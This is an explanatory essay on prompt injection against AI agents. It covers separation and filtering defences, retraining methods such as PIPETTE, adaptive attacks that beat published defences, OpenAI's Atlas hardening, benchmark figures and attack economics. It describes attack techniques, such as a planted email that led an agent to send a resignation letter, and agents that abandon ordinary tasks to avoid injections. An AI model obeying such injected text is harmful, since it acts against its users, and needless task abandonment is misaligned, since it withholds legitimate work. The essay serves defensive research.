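Telling the model to treat outside text as data barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but it didn't stop the attacks. ToolFilter comes closer to real separation because the user's request alone determines which tools the agent may use, but it caused the agent to fail more than a quarter of the tasks. It also missed attacks that needed only a tool the task already required, such as the one for sending money.

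ARGUS, the researchers' own defence, is meant to identify whether outside text should legitimately influence the agent's decision. It divides the text into passages and marks those that conflict with the task or lack support elsewhere. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS traces the details of the action back to the passages they came from. It allows the action only if unmarked passages support it and the action stays within limits drawn from the user's request. When attackers with full knowledge of the system rewrote their injections, their success rate rose only to 5.9 per cent, but they had to finalise each injection before the test and could try it only once.

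This is a good result on tasks that strict separation handles badly. But ARGUS makes these judgements with GPT-4o-mini, so it still relies on a language model to decide what the user has authorised.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests the same difficulty with pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause. Whether the clause is appropriate depends on whether the user has authorised the agent to act or only to read. Prompt Guard 2, an injection classifier, told the emails apart with an AUC of 0.59, little better than guessing. Training with SecAlign made a model more likely to send a message when the user had authorised only reading. These results show that current defences judge delegation badly, which is a weaker claim than the title's.

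Delegation also explains the attacks that succeeded against *Semantic Overlays* (2026), a method that annotates which text is data. In every such attack, the developer had explicitly told the model to use the data as instructions. The paper compares this to a server that runs `eval()`, which executes text as code, on a stranger's input. The model was inconsistent when told to follow a procedure in the data but never to produce a certain string that the procedure would have produced. Results split four to two across six nearly identical versions of one test.

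*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that banning agents from following anything in data would also stop them from learning to use software from its documentation. The paper suggests web browsers as a model. A browser runs scripts from other sites but can restrict what they access, so new code doesn't get the page's full powers. Agents have no equally reliable way to limit what a newly found instruction can make them do. Labels wouldn't provide that limit, because an instruction isn't authorised just because its source is trusted, as *The Devil is in the Context* notes. A detector wouldn't provide it either. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), even a perfect detector shows only that untrusted text is present, not whether the user has authorised the operation.

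Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information to determine what the user wants. Mguni, Ma and Wang prove in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (2026) that when tasks differ in more ways than prompts can express, some different tasks lead to the same prompt, and better training can't remove the resulting errors. In their example, patients with slightly different conditions report the same number on a ten-point pain scale. Their paper isn't about attacks, but the same problem arises when a user delegates a task. One user might write "do what she asks about it" and mean the receipt, while another might mean anything Dana wants. An assistant that has only that sentence can't tell which the user meant, though it can ask.

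### The comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Shadwell and Spânu say that the most effective real attacks now look less like crude commands and more like ordinary persuasion. A 2025 attack they cite, disguised as a routine message about staff changes, worked half the time in a test on ChatGPT. They argue that recognising such a message is as hard for a filter as recognising a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context it would need.

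The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical fault that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. This objection is fair for planted commands. In OpenAI's own example, the message contained instructions for the assistant, so perfect separation would have stopped it however plausible it sounded. The objection doesn't work for the false account number, which could fool an attentive clerk who had no reason to doubt Dana's email.

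Human experience shows that separate channels aren't enough. In IEEE Spectrum, Schneier and Raghavan describe how a fast-food worker judges a strange request by what they can see and hear, who is asking, and what is normal in the job, and stops to think if something feels wrong. Yet in the 1990s and 2000s, a man who phoned restaurants claiming to be a police officer persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. The managers knew the orders came from outside their own minds, but they believed the caller's lie about his authority.

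A manager who never acted on phone calls would have been safe from the caller, but would also have ignored the real police. The case therefore shows why a system that accepts some outside orders needs judgement as well as a way to separate instructions from data. Such systems still needn't all be equally easy to fool, and Schneier and Raghavan think current models are far more gullible than people.

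### Smaller harms and better judgement

Separation would still help a great deal. Without it, an attacker who can plant a command may try to use any tool the assistant has. Under perfect separation, the attacker can influence only the details that the user's request leaves open. If the user asks for a summary, the false account number appears in the summary, though the user might later act on it. If the user asks for a payment, the attacker can steal the whole amount but can't read the mailbox.

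That makes the remaining harm easier to contain. OpenAI's analogy is a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the amount the worker can give away. For the email assistant, a policy like those CaMeL enforces could require approval for payments to any account the user hasn't paid before. Restricting the email to typed values wouldn't be enough, because a thief's account number has the same type as a legitimate one.

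Better judgement could reduce deception too. When Schlichtkrull gave the models a sentence refuting each document and a critical note about its source, the share they passed on fell to 10 per cent or less for all but one of the 19 models, and to zero for eight. He calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug", because an agent that learns from what it reads must be open to persuasion by good evidence. Such evidence is hard to get. The refutations in his test were correct and supplied ready-made, but he reports that the best automated fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60 to 65 per cent of real claims.

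It's less clear that judgement will improve simply because models do. In Schlichtkrull's test without the added evidence, the largest Llama model did worse than the smallest, relaying 95 per cent of the documents against 78.3 per cent. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, relaying 73.3 per cent against 93.3 per cent. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent. That may be right, but OpenAI's post includes no measurements to support it, and Schlichtkrull tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

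### What is left of the broadest claim

In the broadest meaning of the word, an "inherent" weakness affects anything that acts on natural language. Prompt injection in the strict sense is not inherent in that way. If the user's request spells out every step, perfectly separating instructions from data would stop text without authority from acting as an instruction, and the assistant could still read and use the email. A system that acts on language could in principle do this, although nobody has yet built a general-purpose model that does it perfectly.

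Separating instructions from data would leave some semantic vulnerabilities in place, because not all of them are prompt injections. An assistant that relies on outside information it can't check can act on a lie. An assistant that accepts delegated orders can misjudge how far the delegation goes, or obey an attacker who has taken over the account of someone the user trusts. Human assistants have both problems too, and a separate channel for data wouldn't remove either.

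But this claim is much less alarming than it first appears. Query parameters ended SQL injection wherever programmers used them. Anyone can still type a false address into a web form and the database will store it, but nobody considers that a failure of query parameters. The claim also doesn't imply any particular rate of successful attacks, which depends on how much the user delegates and how much the assistant can check.

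## Can case-by-case patching remove the weakness?

No company can yet sell an assistant that separates instructions from data perfectly, so companies look for attacks that work and block them, much as they do with faults in ordinary software. This case-by-case patching leaves in place whatever made the attacks possible.

Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in an email and gets the assistant to forward the last month's mail. The developer could add the sentence to a list of forbidden wordings and discard any email that contains one. A broader patch is a classifier, a separate program that learns from examples to estimate whether a text is an attack. The developer could also retrain the assistant's model on emails containing the attack until it ignores the attack. Any of these patches can stop the original attack but may miss others or block harmless mail.

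### Filters and classifiers

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, compared a list of 75 handwritten patterns of wording, covering ten categories of attack, with two classifiers on a test set of 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. Of the texts the list flagged, 99.2 per cent were attacks, but it caught only 14.1 per cent of the attacks in the set.

Corll's classifier scores a text by the short runs of characters in it, using weights learned from 5,000 examples. It missed 10 of the 248 attacks but flagged 31 of the harmless texts, or about one in nine. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's injection classifier, missed 138 attacks and flagged 14 harmless texts. The comparison favours Corll's classifier because it was trained on the same categories and languages as the test, and Prompt Guard 2 was not.

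Corll then ran both classifiers on 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking contests. Corll's classifier flagged 51.9 per cent of them and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3 per cent. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm cut the 51.9 per cent to 12.3 per cent, but any attack that scores below the new threshold gets through.

These mistakes happen because a quoted attack contains the same characters as a real one. If Dana worked in IT and sent colleagues a warning that quoted a recent injection, the classifier might well discard the warning. A better classifier could learn the signs of quotation, but attackers could then present their commands as quotations.

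### Memorising attacks or learning a rule

Retraining could achieve more than a filter, because the assistant's model also receives the user's request and the role tags. The model might learn a general rule, for example that text in a tool result never starts a new task, which would cover attacks nobody has written yet. But it might only learn to ignore the attacks in its training data. It would do equally well on those attacks in either case, so only a test with new attacks can show which it learned. The finite-coverage lemma shows that a finite set of examples can't guarantee that the model learns the general rule, but leaves open whether it will.

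Corll's project shows how easily memorising can be mistaken for learning. In an early version, 18.6 per cent of the test material for a comparison classifier had leaked into its training data, which would have made the classifier look excellent. Classifiers trained on loosely assembled examples also relied on fragments of words such as "secret" and "password", which indicate a text's subject but not whether it is an attack. Corll therefore matched attacks with harmless texts of similar language, topic, format and length, so that those features no longer distinguished the two.

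Safety training against jailbreaks has a similar gap. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk about her team's work at Google DeepMind, Addepalli (2025) describes a test on a public set of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every request in its original wording. The team used language models to generate natural-sounding questions related in meaning to the originals, and GPT-4o complied with over 90 per cent of them. Defences that slightly alter a prompt and check whether the model's response changes did not lower the attack's success rate.

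Some of the new questions may have been milder than the originals, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Even so, its training had taught it to refuse the original requests but not all requests close to them in meaning. Addepalli concludes that safety training generalises only partly.

A rule against injection should be easier to learn, at least when the user has delegated no authority, because it depends on a command's source rather than its meaning. But patching may still not teach that rule. Similarly, the models that learned to distrust imitated reasoning may have learned to resist one kind of attack without learning to recognise who wrote a text.

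### A larger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collecting more attacks makes retraining work better. It used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which Shilov and colleagues had used against SecAlign. Both attackers are language models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards successful injections.

The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, working on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked it at least once on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

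The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training. One attack used fixed injections, and the other two had a language model rewrite the injection up to about 250 times per task. The most effective attack against each copy hijacked the one trained on 7,132 injections on 19 tasks and the one trained on 4,282 injections on 11.

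The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy what it did on the same task with no attack present. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for a third collection, which the researchers made with their own method.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
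|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. However, the sample is small, and in three of the rows the two collections differ by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap in the top row is eight tasks, but if the two sets of 40 results were independent, two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

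The researchers also chose 40 unusually hard tasks, on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the counts don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail. The experiment is reasonable evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't show that more attacks make a defence worse. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and it gave the best result in every row.

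### Thousands of copies of one trick

He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to mode collapse, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning keeps producing variations on whatever first earned a reward. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing that trick across tasks. Training on thousands of these injections may therefore fix only one weakness.

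Both attackers include measures to prevent repetition, but these respond to differences in the text. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, and RL-Hammer can reward injections that differ in wording or in their overall embedding. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model first explains briefly how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software converts the explanation into a vector $x$ and approximates it with a small dictionary of techniques:

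$$x \approx \gamma_1 d_1 + \gamma_2 d_2 + \dots + \gamma_{32} d_{32}$$

Each vector $d_k$ represents one technique, and the method favours solutions in which most of the weights $\gamma_k$ are zero. An injection that both claims the task is finished and disguises the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list should need only about two nonzero weights.

When the attacker produces a new injection, another language model rates how fully the most relevant techniques in the dictionary explain it. The rating, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is $E$. The attacker then earns a bonus of

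$$r = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't. A successful injection that the dictionary explains almost completely, with $E = 0.9$, earns 0.1. One that uses a largely unfamiliar technique, with $E = 0.2$, earns 0.8. Nonsense earns no bonus however original it is, because it doesn't work. Every 25 training steps, the software adds the new techniques to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit by returning to an earlier trick.

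The same rating also tests the proposed cause. If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, a dictionary built from its collection should explain unseen attacks better and better. On Qwen3-4B, the rating for a set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20 with RL-Hammer's collection. It stagnated or fell after the first two rounds with PISmith's, and reached about 0.60 with PIPETTE's.

This supports the explanation, though nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, and PIPETTE's reward came from the same kind of rating. PIPETTE's collection was also larger as well as more varied, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. Collections of equal size would give a cleaner test. The researchers acknowledge the differences in size and sampling and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

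### Retraining without teaching the agent to give up

An agent can also avoid injections by abandoning any task that involves suspicious text. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15.5 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, down from 40.2 per cent.

The full PIPETTE method therefore also changes the retraining. Before each action, the agent must check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether every tool call it plans serves a goal the user authorised. This is close to perfect separation of instructions from data, so it would also leave Dana's bookkeeper without a receipt.

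The researchers also give the agent feedback on each token $y$ that it writes:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y \mid \text{told to follow the injection})}$$

They can compute this during training because they know which text they planted. If a token would have probability 0.6 after a warning to ignore the injection and 0.1 after an order to follow it, the score is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. A token typical of a hijacked agent gets a negative score. The agent can learn which parts of a response went wrong, whereas a single reward for the whole task gives the same score to giving up and obeying the attacker.

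With the full method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2 per cent of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 64.9 per cent, up from 61.9 per cent before retraining. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in under 0.5 per cent of cases on average against either model. Under one set of fixed attacks, a Qwen3-4B agent was hijacked in 0.24 per cent of cases with Meta's classifier and 1.43 per cent with PIPETTE, but it completed only 16.2 per cent of users' tasks with the classifier, compared with 58.1 per cent with PIPETTE.

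The next table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by the stronger of the two attacks that rewrote their injections. Each earlier defence is a retraining method that others had developed for that model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank its roles.

| Model | Before PIPETTE or a rival defence | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 |
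| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | – | 4 |

These are large improvements on tasks and attacks absent from training, so the agents had learned something more general than a list of wordings. But the attacker had only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and retraining, which they acknowledge can't reveal weaknesses that the retraining creates.

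Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* argues that a vendor's count of successful test attacks is not very informative. It advises companies buying an agent to ask how many distinct techniques the tests covered, how the agent did against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

### Attackers who study the defence

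A stronger attacker studies a defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections this way. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

The team did not need a new kind of attack. For each defence, they chose from four existing approaches the one they thought most likely to work:

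- Calculations on the model's weights show which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks.
- A search program keeps the most promising attacks and has a language model vary them.
- People write attacks by hand, as more than 500 did in an online contest.

All of these methods repeatedly try an attack, score the result and use the score to choose the next attempt. A fixed test set doesn't adapt in this way, so a defence can pass it by handling old attacks well.

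Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are defences that work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the input with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, but the search program succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against both. Participants in the contest found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Three of the 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, had retrained the model on known attacks. The team concludes that none of the 12 is robust.

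Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The results also don't show how much a real attacker would have to spend. The researchers argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way a good cipher is if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. But an attacker hoping to steal a few hundred dollars might not be willing to pay for that much computing.

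### OpenAI's continuous hardening

The argument for patching is that a company can keep finding attacks before outsiders do, even if it never finds them all. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a programme that aims to do this for the Atlas browser's agent, which can read pages, click and type for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before settling on a final version.

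In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The attacker also found techniques that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, focusing on attacks that currently work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and the safeguards around the model. By December 2025, OpenAI had released one retrained model to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers use.

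OpenAI has some advantages over outsiders in finding attacks. It has large amounts of computing power and access to the model's weights, and its attacker can use the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to users. But an outsider needs only one attack that OpenAI has missed. OpenAI's post describes the process but gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how well the process works. The post also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites when possible and to avoid broad requests to handle their email, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't rely on retraining alone.

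OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a successor programme, announced in July. GPT-Red is an attacker trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI says its latest models had already scored too close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative. Given what Nasr and colleagues found, such scores justify building stronger attackers but do not yet justify trusting the models. Another reason for caution is that Guo and colleagues' trained attacker was still improving when their experiment with GPT-5 Mini ended.

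### What the recent figures measure

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on capabilities and safety that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. On an indirect-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

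Anthropic published those figures, but Gray Swan has since released its own tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes its measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. This is a less demanding test than 15 rounds of revision against one target. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent.

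The tracker also covers Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither news account gives a separate injection rate for them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 97.13 per cent robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, another of its recent models. If that is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. The figure is second-hand, and comparing it with Gray Swan's would require knowing how many attempts each attacker had.

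Safeguards around the model can change a result even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, against the browser agent running on Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. In an earlier test on Opus 4.5, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, while the previous ones cut it only to 7.6. A low success rate against a finished product may therefore be weak evidence that the model itself resists attacks.

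The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This makes it hard to argue that patching achieves nothing. But if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, whose safeguards may account for part of it.

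However, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests the models on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures, just as the developers have an interest in reporting low attack success rates.

The tests also differ too much for the figures to form a single trend, and the published rates don't separate the effect of training on discovered attacks from the effects of better reasoning, different training methods or outside safeguards. Some models have become much harder to attack, but patching may be only part of the reason.

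### Why a hundred attempts are not one attempt repeated

Suppose each attempt on the email assistant has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The attacker fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

This is why a 1 per cent chance per attempt becomes 63 per cent over 100 attempts: $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37.

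We can check the assumption against published results for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

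| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Measured success after more attempts | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

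The measured rates are all lower than independence would predict, and the gap is large after 100 or 200 attempts. The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one inbox in 100 might fall to every attack and the other 99 to none. A single attempt on a random inbox would succeed 1 per cent of the time, but so would 100 attempts on that inbox. More generally, if $p$ varies from task to task and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks,

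$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n$$

Even when attempts on each task are independent, variation between tasks can only lower the overall rate. The type of task also matters a great deal. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same Opus 4.6 failed without safeguards in place.

An attacker who learns from failure raises the success rate, since the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. In one of Shilov and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B resisted every fixed attack, but an attacker trained against it succeeded in 97 of 100 cases. Based on the fixed attacks, the formula would have predicted no successes, however many attempts the attacker made. For a real assistant with a 1 per cent failure rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could therefore be higher or lower than 63 per cent.

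### Making attacks cost more than they yield

Vassilev's proof about guardrails doesn't establish that every guardrail fails, but the remedy he proposes doesn't depend on that proof. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he wants testers to search constantly for new attacks and developers to update their guardrails after each discovery. He also wants organisations to limit the damage from attacks that get through and to recover quickly. The goal is to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". OpenAI similarly aims to keep raising the cost of attacking Atlas.

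An attacker who wants money will usually stop sooner, when an attack costs more than it yields. Let $C$ be the cost of finding an injection that works, $N$ the number of assistants it reaches before the developer patches it, $p$ its chance of success against each, and $V$ the yield from one success. If sending the emails costs almost nothing, the attack is profitable on average when

$$N p V > C$$

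Suppose an attacker spends 10,000 dollars to find an injection that works on 1 per cent of assistants and yields 50 dollars each time it works. Each email carrying the injection earns 50 cents on average, so the attacker has to reach 20,000 assistants to break even. If the developer patches the attack after it has reached 5,000, the attacker loses 7,500 dollars. A patch that stops only this injection is still worthwhile if the next one is also expensive to find.

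Patching raises $C$ by removing the attacks that are easiest to find, and fast patching reduces $N$. Both effects are weaker for open models. Attackers can search for injections on their own copies, where the developer can't see their attempts, and people who downloaded an old version may never replace it.

The calculation also changes when a single target is valuable. If an assistant has access to company secrets worth a million dollars, the same injection, with its 1 per cent chance of success, is worth 10,000 dollars against that assistant alone. The attacker breaks even with one email, before the developer has anything to patch. The company can still reduce $V$, for instance by denying the assistant access to the secrets or letting it email only approved addresses.
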